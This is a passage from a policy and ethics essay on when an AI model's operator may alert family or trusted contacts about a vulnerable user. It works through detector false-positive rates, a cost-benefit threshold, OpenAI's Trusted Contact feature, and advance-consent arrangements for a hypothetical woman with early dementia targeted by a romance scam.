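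The assumption that reviewers and the software err independently is optimistic, since reviewers read the same words that misled the software. If a woman writes that she has sent "him" another $500 and never mentions that he is her grandson, a reviewer may make the same mistake as the software. If reviewers dismissed only 70% of the false flags, about 3,000 would become alerts, and only 21% of all alerts would be right.

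The detector also runs every week. If its mistakes were random, a user who was never in danger would have a 41% chance of at least one false flag in a year, and about a 3% chance of a false alert after review. But the mistakes probably affect the same people repeatedly, such as a novelist writing about suicide or a grandmother who supports relatives abroad. Their families would get most of the false alerts, and might ignore a later alert that was correct.

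### How sure should the operator be?

Let *p* be the probability that someone is in danger, *B* the net benefit of a correct alert and *C* the cost of a false one. Sending an alert has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, so it does more good than harm on average if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and therefore

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

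In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule of this form for deciding when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

If a correct alert does ten times as much good as a false one does harm, *p* must exceed 1/11, or about 9%. On average, the detector's flags in the example are just below this threshold, and the reviewed alerts are well above it. If the good and the harm are equal, *p* must exceed 50%, and the reviewed alerts are still above the threshold. If a false alert does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 67%, and the reviewed alerts are below it. An operator should apply the rule to each case rather than rely on these averages, since some flags rest on much stronger evidence than others.

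*B* is the alert's benefit over the best alternative, not over doing nothing. If warning Ruth and asking her bank to hold the payments would achieve 90% of what telling her daughter would, *B* falls from ten times *C* to equal *C*, and the threshold rises from 9% to 50%. But warnings may achieve less than designers hope. In an experiment with a scam-detection system, *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) found no significant difference between people who got a single warning and people who got none. Guidance at each stage of the scam worked better. The participants knew they might face a scam, so the effect could differ for someone who trusts the caller.

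Dementia services already make judgements of this kind. Hine, Nilforooshan and Barnaghi (2022), in *Ethical considerations in design and implementation of home-based smart care for dementia*, describe a British system that uses home sensors to look for signs of trouble, including urine infections. People set the alert threshold after considering the possible consequences of a false positive or a miss. Too many alerts could waste clinicians' time and lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Setting thresholds for each person, based on their own measurements, reduced alerts to a manageable number.

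A false alert does little harm in that system, because it goes to a clinical team, which might suggest a visit to the doctor. A false alert about Ruth would do more harm, because her daughter would still know about the romance after the man turned out to be honest.

### Is confidentiality just another cost?

The formula counts Ruth's confidentiality as part of *C*, alongside embarrassment and wasted time. Many people would object that a right can't be traded against benefits in this way. The 500 people whom the company wrongly exposes gain nothing from the 810 correct alerts. A doctor may not reveal one patient's secrets to help two others. On Feinberg's view, Ruth's authority over her own affairs means that the operator may not weigh the benefit at all. Raising *C* doesn't meet the objection, because a large enough *B* would still outweigh *C*.

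A defender of the formula can reply that any rule that permits disclosure means accepting some mistakes. A US broker needs a "reasonable belief" before calling a trusted contact, and that is also a threshold, although nobody has put a number on it. Criminal courts recognise a right not to be punished for something one didn't do, yet they convict people on less than certainty. A company that won't state its threshold still applies one, but outsiders can't see how many false alerts it accepts.

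Both points can be right if they answer different questions. Ruth's right affects whether an alert is permissible in cases like hers, and an informed refusal by someone with capacity still counts when *p* passes 9%. If something else justifies an alert, such as her earlier agreement, the formula helps decide how much evidence the operator needs. Her right also affects who chooses the numbers. A company that sets *B* by what a lawsuit would cost it and *C* by how many customers complain is weighing its own interests instead of Ruth's.

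### How accurate are detectors of a mental health crisis?

The hypothetical rate of one person in 1,000 is realistic for some dangers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that finding a useful share of such rare cases means accepting some false positives.

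Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a filter built by Verily, the company where almost all of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages, the filter flagged 99.0% of those that described a crisis and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the rest. But half of the messages described a crisis, and about nine in ten of those did so explicitly. On 794 messages from an outside dataset, the filter flagged 98.2% of the crisis messages but wrongly flagged 14.1% of the rest. The team calculated that if one message in 200 described a crisis, 38% of the filter's flags would be right if it were as accurate as in the first test, and only 3.4% if it were as accurate as in the second. They concluded that even the best filters would raise too many false alarms to act without human oversight.

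In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied 20,000 real conversations from Ash, a mental health app whose maker employs four of the six researchers. Clinicians read a random 600 without knowing how the software had classified them, and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used as a detector had flagged all six, along with five others. So 6 of its 11 flags (55%) were right, compared with 8% in the example, mainly because one conversation in 100 on the app involved these subjects, ten times the rate in the example.

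This table applies the published accuracy figures to a population in which one case in 1,000 is real.

| Detector and test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 90% | 99% | 8% |
| Verily filter, simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 11% |
| Verily filter, outside dataset | 98.2% | 85.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenAI moderation filter, Verily's simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 30% |
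| Language model, Ash conversations | 100% | 99.2% | 11% |

The OpenAI filter does best in the last column only because it did not flag more than half of the crises. Ash's 100% is based on six cases, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. One user of the app had invented a private code of symbols and colours for different levels of risk, and the app's separate safety classifier did not flag the messages the user later wrote only in that code.

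These tests measured whether a message or conversation contained certain content, not whether the writer was in danger. Someone may mention suicidal thoughts they have had for years and don't intend to act on, while someone in much greater danger may say only that they are tired. Finding such content also doesn't by itself mean the family needs to be told. In all six confirmed cases, the app itself had given the user details of crisis services.

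A system can also send too few alerts. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports tests of the notifications that ChatGPT sends to parents who have linked their account to a teenager's. Testers sent 450 prompts from one linked teen account, including 251 that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to warrant crisis resources, and the parent account received two notifications. Testers also posed as teenagers in crisis for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts, which produced no notifications. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before notifications work, but some of the new accounts had been linked that long. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) says OpenAI disputed the findings.

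Two out of 251 doesn't measure the system's sensitivity, because nobody would want a notification for every prompt, and some prompts warrant a helpline number but not a message to a parent. The testers suspected that the system waits for signs to accumulate over weeks. Waiting would reduce false alerts about teenagers who make one dark joke, but it would also miss a first disclosure from someone who had asked only about homework before. The feature is for teenagers, but a daughter who relied on a similar one for her mother could also be falsely reassured.

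### Scams and memory problems

Ruth's assistant would have to recognise a swindle that unfolds over months. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, built a system for this. It summarises a conversation after the first three messages and then checks it again every few messages, more often if the threat seems high. It looks for signs such as contradictions in the sender's identity, requests for secrecy and a move to another channel. It identified all 83 scams in a public collection of romance frauds and correctly classified 97.8% of a more varied set of 278 conversations.

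If such a system wrongly flagged even 2% of ordinary conversations, and one in 1,000 was a scam, fewer than 5% of its flags would be right. Other results are less impressive. *Scam Shield* (2025) found that a combination of models missed about 27% of romance scams, more than for other kinds of scam, because romance scams rely more on emotional manipulation than on obvious talk of money. In the study of warnings mentioned above, commercial models had an average false-positive rate of 24%, compared with 2% for a smaller model trained for the task. The system built by Adnan and colleagues also reads the suspected scammer's messages, whereas Ruth's assistant may have only her account of them. Their system gives its advice to the user, so a false alarm reveals nothing to anyone else.

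Detecting cognitive decline from speech is even less accurate. Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood (2025), in *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment*, pooled published studies and found an average sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 77%. If 100 of 1,000 older users had mild cognitive impairment, a detector this accurate would flag 80 of them and 207 others. Most of the studies used set tasks, such as describing a picture or retelling a story, which make speech easier to compare than a chat about the pharmacy does. *DiAbot*, a paper on a screening chatbot, cites a more accurate system that used conversation, with 85% sensitivity and 88% specificity for early dementia. At that accuracy, 85 of the 193 flags in the same group would be right. An assistant that told the other 108 families that their relative might have dementia would do a lot of harm, and a doctor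 would have to check every flag anyway.

Ruth has told the assistant that she is sending money to a man she met online. Among people who say that, the proportion who are dealing with a swindler must be far higher than one in 1,000, and the assistant might reasonably put the probability above 50%. So in her case, whether her daughter's involvement would help may matter more than the uncertainty about fraud.

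### How much can human review fix?

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* says that trained people review every notification before it goes out, and that the company tries to finish each review within an hour. It also warns that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

Reviewers can remove many false flags. In one month's sample from Ash, clinicians read 276 conversations that the language model had flagged and the app's classifier had not, and dismissed 231. Pairs of clinicians agreed 97% of the time across the whole audit, but they were judging what the text contained. Predicting what someone will do is much harder, and Nelson and colleagues cite research on suicide attempts in which clinicians' predictions were only slightly better than chance. The 90% and 95% in the invented example are probably too optimistic for reviewers who have to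 decide whether a stranger is in danger.

Review also takes a lot of work if the software is to miss few cases. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* tested tools for finding dangerous problems in messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes. No tool or combination was accurate enough to work alone. Passing a message to a clinician whenever at least two tools flagged it caught 94% of the hazards, but clinicians would have had to read 878 of every 1,000 messages.

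ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, according to Common Sense Media. With that many users, the hypothetical detector would produce almost 11 million flags a week. At five minutes per flag, reading them would take about 23,000 full-time reviewers. A company could reduce that number by monitoring only people who had signed up for alerts, which would also keep strangers from reading everyone else's messages. It could also raise the detector's threshold, but the detector would then miss more people.

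### When the caregiver is the danger

A correct alert can still do harm if the operator sends it to the person who is endangering the adult. The *UK Study of Abuse and Neglect of Older People* (O'Keeffe, Hills and colleagues, 2007) surveyed people aged 66 and over living at home about mistreatment by relatives, close friends and care workers. Among those who reported any in the past year, 51% named a partner, 49% another family member, 13% a care worker and 5% a close friend, with some naming more than one person. The study's main figures left out strangers, such as online swindlers, so they don't show that relatives are the greater danger overall.

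In *Abuse of people with dementia by family carers* (2009), Cooper, Selwood and colleagues asked 220 family carers in England about their own behaviour towards the person with dementia. About half admitted to some abusive behaviour in the previous three months, and a third to a level the researchers considered important. Most of it was verbal, such as shouting, and only three carers reported physical abuse. Many of these carers were probably exhausted rather than cruel. An urgent alert about another problem could make things worse for both the carer and the person they care for.

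The formula can include this risk. Suppose an alert about someone in danger does good worth 10*C* if the recipient is safe, but harm worth 20*C* if the recipient is the abuser. If one recipient in ten is the abuser, the average benefit *B* falls to 7*C*, and the operator needs to be 12.5% sure that the person is in danger, instead of 9%. If one in three is the abuser, *B* falls to zero, and the operator shouldn't send the alert however sure it is of the danger.

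The risk of alerting the person who caused the harm depends on what the vulnerable adult has said. When someone has fallen, few of the people an operator might contact will have caused the fall. When someone describes being frightened at home, the nearest relative is a likely cause. In one simulated message from the Verily test, somebody described "always walking on eggshells when he's around". A filter could correctly classify this as possible abuse without identifying "he". If he is the husband, and the system contacts the next of kin, he will learn that his wife has been talking about him.

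An assistant can reduce the risk by asking each user, while they are alone, whether there is anyone it should never contact. The answer would need to stay hidden from relatives who can see the settings. But a woman whose son checks her phone may be afraid to name him, so a missing name doesn't prove that he is safe to contact.

### What the person may lose

Ruth's daughter isn't abusive, as far as anyone knows, but she may respond to an alert by doing much more than the danger requires. She might respond to three doubtful payments by taking over all of her mother's money or looking for a care home. The operator can limit what its message says but can't control how a frightened relative responds. Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues warn that people with dementia may come to depend on others to interpret and act on an algorithm's output. If Ruth can't remember the payments well enough to explain them,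 her daughter may simply believe the alert.

Driving gives the clearest evidence of how a justified warning can both help and hurt. *Physicians' Warnings for Unfit Drivers and the Risk of Trauma from Road Crashes* (Redelmeier, Yarnell and colleagues, 2012) followed more than 100,000 patients in Ontario whose doctors had warned them that they might be unfit to drive. In the year after the warning, their rate of serious crashes as drivers fell by about 45%, which presumably protected other road users too. But they also made more emergency visits for depression and fewer return visits to the doctor who had warned them. Some patients lost a way of getting around, and some apparently lost trust in their doctor.

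Ruth's payments don't endanger other people the way unsafe driving does, so an alert about them is justified only if it benefits her. Keeping her savings may well be worth an awkward month with her daughter. But if her daughter also takes away her bank card and her Sunday outings, Ruth may lose more of her ordinary life because of the alert than she would have lost because of the man.

### Do people confide less when secrets can get out?

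Promises of confidentiality can affect whether patients disclose sensitive information and return for care. Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) tested this with 562 high-school students in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*. Each student listened to a recording of a visit in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Promises of confidentiality raised the share willing to disclose sensitive information from 39% to about 47%. Of those who heard the unconditional promise, 72% said they would return to the doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard about the exceptions.

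This was a randomised experiment, so the promises probably caused the difference. But it measured what teenagers said they would do after hearing a recording. The hotline survey by Lippy and colleagues and the interviews by Meng and colleagues suggest a similar effect in adults, but are weaker evidence. None of these studies measured how many people with dementia would stop confiding in an assistant that could alert their family.

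Even a modest effect would matter. Suppose that, in the invented example, a fifth of the people in danger stop mentioning it once they learn about the alerts. The detector can then find at most 800 of them, and after review the company sends 648 correct alerts instead of 810. The 200 who stay silent also lose the assistant's own warnings and its help in finding someone to talk to. The threshold formula leaves out this loss when the operator applies it to one alert at a time, so each alert can look worthwhile even though the policy as a whole discourages people from mentioning danger.

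Hiding the policy would mislead people about how safe their secrets were, and it would keep them talking only until the first news story about an unexpected alert. An operator can limit the loss more honestly by sending alerts for only a few dangers and telling users which ones. Ruth might keep discussing the man freely if she knew that only an immediate threat to her life could trigger an alert.

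### What monitoring does to everyone else

The company in the example scans the conversations of a million people to find 810. Almost all of the million are in no danger and will never set off an alert, but they too give up some privacy.

*A Digital Cage is Still a Cage* (Crowther and McGregor, 2022) describes how such technology could harm older people in their homes. Devices in bedrooms and bathrooms may record and share intimate details, which threatens the right to privacy. A system that locks the door when someone tries to leave at an unscheduled time may deprive them of their liberty. Technology that decides for people with cognitive impairments may repeat the substitute decision-making that denied them legal standing in the past. If a family or care provider replaces visits with monitoring, the person may have little contact with the community they live in.

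The title adapts a remark by Lady Hale, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, that "a gilded cage is still a cage". She made it in *Cheshire West*, a decision the court has since overruled, but the concerns about privacy and isolation did not depend on it.

Crowther and McGregor also say that monitoring may let someone postpone or avoid a move into a care home, and that software could spot signs of abuse or unusual bank card spending. Ruth might gladly accept some scanning if the alternative were losing her flat. They would require her meaningful consent, which means she must understand the risks as well as the benefits. If monitoring is part of formal care, the provider must also offer a version of that care without the technology, and she must be able to change her mind without getting worse care.

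Consent is hard to maintain when people forget the technology is there. Hine and colleagues note that people tend to become less aware of passive monitoring over time, and that reminding them may make them feel watched. Ruth could forget within a week that software scans her messages for signs of danger. A short monthly reminder would be mildly unpleasant, but without one she may tell the assistant things she would never say if she remembered the scanning.

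## Can consent given in advance justify an alert the person later opposes?

A company could ask Ruth, before anything goes wrong, whom her assistant may contact and about what. Permission given beforehand for an alert in specified circumstances is called advance consent. It works smoothly if she still agrees when the time comes, but if she objects, someone has to decide whether her earlier consent outweighs her objection.

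### How ChatGPT's Trusted Contact works

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature for adults that extends the notifications parents of linked teenagers can receive. According to heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises*, OpenAI introduced its protections for teenagers in September 2025, after the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI rejected their accusations.

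An alert goes through six steps:

1. The user enters one adult's name and email address in ChatGPT's settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose somebody else.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious danger of suicide.
4. If it detects any, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to approach the contact first.
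5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation.
6. If the reviewers also think the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message giving the general reason and asking them to check in. It contains nothing from the chat itself.

According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the user must be warned before a reviewer reads the conversation or the contact is alerted. Several of the rules for doctors and therapists require no such warning.

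Users can remove their contact at any time, so Trusted Contact doesn't bind them. But someone in a crisis may type "please don't tell him" without opening the settings. The process OpenAI describes gives users no way to stop the alert except removing the contact, and it doesn't cover what happens if they do that before reviewers have finished. The feature can therefore send an alert the user opposes because removing the contact takes more effort than objecting in the chat. If someone is too distressed to look for the setting, leaving the contact in place is weak evidence that they still agree.

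Users also can't cancel privately, because the contact they remove gets a brief notification, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. This is fair to a friend who was relying on the feature, but it could deter a woman from removing her husband if she named him because he was standing next to her.

### Who uses it?

Trusted Contact would do nothing about the man Ruth met online, because it covers only suicide. At launch OpenAI described the trigger more broadly, as self-harm.

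Many people who could benefit from ChatGPT's feature for users in crisis may not know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a reporter who uses ChatGPT checked with her editor and several other users in September, and none of them had ever been alerted to the feature. A colleague then opened a new account, and the set-up didn't mention it. When she asked the voice version about it, ChatGPT said she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT may suggest it to people who are typing and seem to be in serious distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

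Suggesting that someone name a contact during a crisis loses much of the benefit of asking in advance. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally the company would offer the option to everyone before any emergency. People in peer support groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside had wanted something similar that they could set up while thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that the option would reach people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. They often believe they are a burden, and a prompt from a chatbot may not persuade them to name somebody.

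### Alerts in products for older adults

ElliQ is a talking robot for older people who spend most of their time alone. It can notify a caregiver if its user feels unwell. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the code of ethics of ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics. Two of its seven authors work for the company, and the paper covers what the developers intended, not how the robot behaves in people's homes. The code allows data sharing only with "explicit and specific permission from the user". The developers discussed whether a caregiver who pays for the robot should have a claim on its data, and they gave control to the user. Caregivers can suggest goals, but ElliQ doesn't promote a goal until the user agrees to it.

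According to ElliQ's answers to customers, the robot will report changes such as pain to a primary contact if the user explicitly consents. ElliQ's page for contacts also promises updates on how the user slept. The Robot Report describes a later version for caregivers, which alerts them to "significant changes in health or behavior". Someone who agrees to reports about pain probably knows what she is agreeing to, but a change in behavior could be almost anything. For example, a 78-year-old woman might become cheerful and stay up late because she is in love.

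ElliQ can't access financial data even if the user asks it to, so it would have information about Ruth's payments only if she mentioned them. The company says it did not design the robot for people with severe cognitive impairment, whose consent would be hardest to keep up to date.

Other products rely on sensors. AARP describes one that uses a device called the Tempo Series 3 to detect small changes in someone's daily routine. It also measures humidity, since dry air may mean that nobody has showered. Relatives get the alerts through an app. AARP also reports that the founder of another company, Caregiver Smart Solutions, tried putting a camera in his father's home. His father covered it up, which made his wishes clear without a settings menu. Someone who talks to an assistant all day can't object in the same way, because there is no lens to cover.

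### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Some psychiatric patients use a self-binding directive, which gives advance consent that is meant to hold even if they later object. Psychiatrists also call it a Ulysses contract, after a scene in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs to be freed.

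*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* describes the psychiatric version, which the patient and treatment team write together and sign. In it, the patient consents in advance to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, and they can't revoke the directive during the kind of crisis it covers. The Netherlands has explicit legal provisions for these directives, while Germany has none. Under the Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, in force since 2020, patients set out when compulsory care should start and what it should involve, but a judge must still authorise the care.

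In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed people who might use such a directive, through the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. They asked whether others should respect an advance care plan even if the person no longer agreed with it during an episode of illness. Of the 932 respondents who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 77% thought this was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% thought it was a bad idea.

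Of the 565 people who also gave usable reasons, 463 were in favour, and 89% of those said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "I don't want anyone to listen to me when I am unwell." Another, who had already given staff permission to detain them if necessary, explained, "It gives back the power to me." Only 13% of supporters mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing risk.

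Of the 65 opponents, 33 raised practical problems, such as a plan being out of date by the time anyone used it. Twenty-six thought their wishes during an episode could still be valid, and 26 objected that overruling them would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One enjoyed being manic, got a lot done, and expected psychiatrists to push for treatment anyway. Another had a very controlling family and was afraid of being committed to the plan forever. An undecided respondent asked, "How do you know someone else has not befriended that person for financial gain?" Ruth faces a similar danger, but a swindler would probably want her to cancel a directive rather than sign one.

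Only 5.6% of the people on the mailing list responded, and those who gave reasons were mostly well-educated white British women. The question's opening line, that some people think such statements are a good idea, may also have encouraged them to agree. But about a third had been detained under mental health law at least once, and supporters had been detained somewhat more often than opponents, so many supporters knew from experience what they were agreeing to.

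These answers are awkward for the UN Committee that wants to abolish involuntary treatment. The Committee supports advance planning, but it wants people to say in a directive when it takes effect, so that this doesn't depend on someone else finding that they lack capacity.

### Can an earlier self bind a later one?

Applied to alerts, the argument for self-binding goes like this:

1. Someone with capacity can decide what others should do in a future situation, including whom they should tell.
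2. She foresees that her judgement will be impaired in that situation and that she will object.
3. The situation arises as she described it.
4. Her objection comes from the impairment, not from a real change of mind.
5. So telling that person carries out her decision, even though she now objects.

The argument works fairly well for someone with bipolar disorder. Suppose a woman tells her assistant to message her sister if she goes three nights without sleep and starts buying things on credit. She has done this twice before, so she knows how she behaves at such times. In April it happens again, and the assistant messages her sister despite her objections, on the expectation that she will later approve. By June she is well and can judge whether the message helped or came too early. If she is angry about it, she can cancel the arrangement.

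The argument for relying on advance consent is weaker in dementia. Ruth has not experienced it before, so when she signs she has to guess what she will be like and what she will want. Most people in the survey by Gergel and colleagues described a definite shift in their thinking when they fell ill. But Ruth's decline is gradual and uneven, so it will often be unclear whether she is objecting because of the dementia or because she has reconsidered.

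The common forms of dementia also don't go away, so Ruth won't recover and then thank the company or complain about the alert. The company therefore never gets the evidence that could best show whether it did the right thing. A patient treated during a manic episode returns to the life that the treatment protected, but Ruth will have to live with the consequences of the alert as the person she has become by then. Dworkin would give her earlier values more authority over that life than Dresser would.

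While Ruth's dementia is mild, the assistant can partly make up for this by asking her again, on a better morning, about an objection she made in the evening. A week after she signs, it could also send a practice alert, with her agreement, to show her what it is like when her contact rings. She may decide that she never wants that call again. As her good mornings become rarer, her permission should carry less weight the longer ago she last confirmed it.

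None of this applies if Ruth has capacity when she objects, because any adult with capacity may change her mind, even unwisely. Gergel and colleagues mention a proposal to enforce directives regardless of the person's capacity at the time, which they call the most controversial of the proposed models. Most people in their survey seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only when they could no longer decide about treatment. Alerts need the same condition, so advance consent can outweigh Ruth's objection only if she can no longer decide, even with help, who should be told.

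### What people with early dementia choose

*Advance Planning for Technology Use in Dementia Care* (Berridge, Turner and colleagues, 2022) tested Let's Talk Tech, a web tool for planning ahead about the use of technology in care. Someone with mild Alzheimer's disease completes it with their main supporter, with no professional present. It covers location tracking, sensors in the home, web cameras and artificial companion robots. The tool explains what each technology does and its main risks and benefits, then records whether the person would want it and on what conditions. It also offers alternatives, so the person can refuse a device and still get help. The pair can reread and change the record later.

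Of 33 pairs who enrolled, 29 finished. Berridge (2024), in *Technologies for Caregiving and Aging in Place*, lists what the 29 people with Alzheimer's disease said they wanted:

| Option | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know if a technology is monitoring me (one gave no answer) | 27 | 0 | 1 |
| To be asked again, in case my feelings change | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| To stop using it if I become uncomfortable | 26 | 2 | 1 |
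| To pause it when I want privacy | 25 | 4 | 0 |

Nearly all of these 29 people wanted to be able to stop, whereas most of the people with bipolar disorder wanted others to hold them to their plans. The two groups were answering different questions, since a web camera isn't treatment for psychosis, and the 29 weren't asked whether a wish to stop should still count once the person no longer understands what the device is for. Still, their situation was much closer to Ruth's, and their answers are a reason not to offer her an arrangement she can't leave.

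In Berridge's larger survey of 825 adults, 74% called it extremely important to be able to pause a technology at home. Two-thirds thought it very or extremely important for their main supporter to check now and then whether they had changed their minds.

Supporters also seem to have learned from the tool. Berridge reports that their knowledge of the person's preferences became 30.5% more accurate. By contrast, talking beforehand often made no difference in the research on medical decisions. But these supporters answered questions after going through the choices together, and there was no comparison group, so the pilot can't show how much they would remember two years later. Some participants wanted to share the written record more widely. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks* by asking 15 pairs whom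 they would include.

All but one of the 29 pairs were couples, but Ruth would probably be sitting next to her daughter, who might receive the alerts. In Berridge's earlier study of parents and adult children, whenever the two disagreed about a device, the child favoured it. According to Berridge, families who have to settle such disagreements on their own persuade, pressure, moralise, issue ultimatums, override the person, or hide the device.

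### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney can remain valid after the person who signed it loses capacity. This kind is called durable in the United States and lasting in England and Wales. England and Wales have two types, one for money and property and the other for health and welfare.

The English version has useful protections against pressure. An independent person, who can't be a relative, must certify that the signer understands the document and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure to get it signed. The attorney can't use the power until a public office has registered it, and the signer can revoke it while they still have the capacity to do so.

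A power of attorney settles who may act for someone, but not who should receive an alert. If Ruth gives Joan power over her finances, Joan can pay the rent and deal with the bank, but she can't authorise an alert that Ruth refuses while Ruth has the capacity to refuse it. If Ruth loses that capacity, an attorney whose authority covers the decision may be able to agree on her behalf, but must act for her benefit and within the limits she set.

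Ruth may prefer something like a broker's trusted contact, a friend who will ring her but has no control over her savings. Or she could let her attorney see her bank statements now. The attorney would notice large payments, and nobody at an AI company would need to read what Ruth says about love, but the attorney would also see Ruth's other spending.

### An arrangement for Ruth

Suppose it is a month after Ruth's diagnosis, and she hasn't met the man yet. She knows that her memory is failing and that people like her lose money to swindlers. She could give the company that runs her assistant these instructions:

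1. If I need help with money, tell my friend Joan. If you can't reach her within two days, tell the fraud team at my bank. Don't look for anybody else.
2. Do this only if I have sent more than $1,000 in a month to someone I have never met in person, and on two different mornings I couldn't tell you roughly how much.
3. Tell them only that I asked for this message in case I needed help with money, and that they should ring me. Never pass on my conversations or anything about my private life.
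4. Before you tell anyone, tell me. Do it in the morning, aloud and in writing, and show me the message.
5. Then wait two days. I have asked my bank to hold new payments to that person in the meantime.
6. If I object, stop, and ask me again the next morning. If I can explain what this arrangement is for and what might happen without it, my answer stands, and I can cancel everything without giving a reason. If I can't, an independent assessor must see me. You may send the message only if the assessor finds that I can't make this decision, even with help.
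7. Every six months, ask me when I am alone whether I still want this. If I am able to decide and don't say yes, it ends. If I am no longer able to decide, it lasts one more year at most.
8. Never contact anyone on my private list. Nobody in my family may see the list.
9. If I, or an advocate I choose, think you have made a mistake, someone outside your company must look at it before you send anything. If you have already told Joan something wrong, correct it with her.

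The trigger combines a fact about the payments with a sign that Ruth is losing track of them. Either could be harmless by itself, since a large gift may be deliberate and people forget sums that don't matter. Ruth chose the trigger herself, much as the UN Committee would want, though the Committee would object to the assessor.

The extra year in the seventh clause is a compromise. If the arrangement ended when Ruth lost capacity, it would stop just when she might need it, but if it had no end date, a form she signed at 78 could still determine who hears about her at 85. A year gives someone with legal authority time to decide what should replace the arrangement, using what Ruth wrote as evidence.

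Before the arrangement starts, Ruth should meet alone with an independent witness, much like the person who certifies an English power of attorney. The witness asks her to explain the arrangement in her own words and to say what she would change. A week later, the assistant asks her to confirm it. This would cost far more than having her tick a box, and a company might reasonably offer it only for a few serious dangers.

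### Pressure at the kitchen table

Now suppose that Ruth's daughter, who is worried and means well, brings the forms and helps her fill them in. "Put me down," she says. "Who else would it be?" Ruth writes her daughter's name to avoid an argument.

If Ruth gives a name in front of a relative, it should therefore count only after she has repeated it to the witness in private. The witness should ask an open question and not suggest a name. This won't always work, since Ruth may expect her daughter to ask afterwards what she said. The witness can tell the daughter that these choices are confidential, so that Ruth doesn't have to refuse to answer.

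The daughter might next suggest a limit of $50, or an alert about "anything unusual". The company shouldn't offer anyone a trigger as vague as the second. It could also set a minimum for the dollar limit and ask Ruth, when she is alone, what she normally spends on presents, friends and charity. If she gives her church $200 a month, a $50 limit would trigger repeated alerts about her ordinary spending.

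If the company never sends transcripts, Ruth's daughter can't pressure her into sharing them. Likewise, if the assistant always tells Ruth before it alerts anyone, a relative can't persuade her to give up that warning because it "would only upset her". These fixed limits will frustrate some users who sincerely want their families to see everything, but those users can still show a relative their phones.

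The daughter has a better argument against the two-day wait, because Ruth could send the man everything in that time. The bank hold is meant to prevent this. If the bank refuses to set one up, Ruth might send another payment during the wait, and the witness should make sure she knows that before she signs. Some people would choose one day instead of two. Nobody should be able to remove the wait entirely, because they would then have no chance to object or correct a mistake.

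Ruth's right to cancel is the most obvious target for pressure. A frightened daughter may tell Ruth that she can go on living alone only if she promises never to cancel. No form can prevent an ultimatum, but the company can make it harder to enforce by letting Ruth cancel without notifying anybody. This differs from OpenAI's practice, and it is unfair to a contact who thinks the arrangement is still running. The company should therefore tell Joan, when she accepts, that the arrangement may end at any time without notice and that silence doesn't mean Ruth is safe. Joan should also be free to leave, and to do so faster than ChatGPT's contacts can. According to OpenAI's *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, they have to write to support, and their removal may take up to a week.

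The family shouldn't choose the assessor either, or a daughter who thinks her mother can no longer decide could find one who agrees. Independent assessors may need training. In 2021 Berridge informally surveyed 42 investigators from adult protective services in Washington State. Thirty-one didn't know what to recommend if someone lacked the capacity to consent to a monitoring device, and 25 had seen cases in which they couldn't tell whether the person had been consulted.

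Each renewal gives relatives another chance to pressure Ruth, but it also lets her withdraw in private. The assistant should ask her on a morning when nobody is visiting and shouldn't tell the family the date. During the final year, when Ruth can no longer decide, the assessor should be able to end the arrangement early if it turns out that someone pressured her into it.

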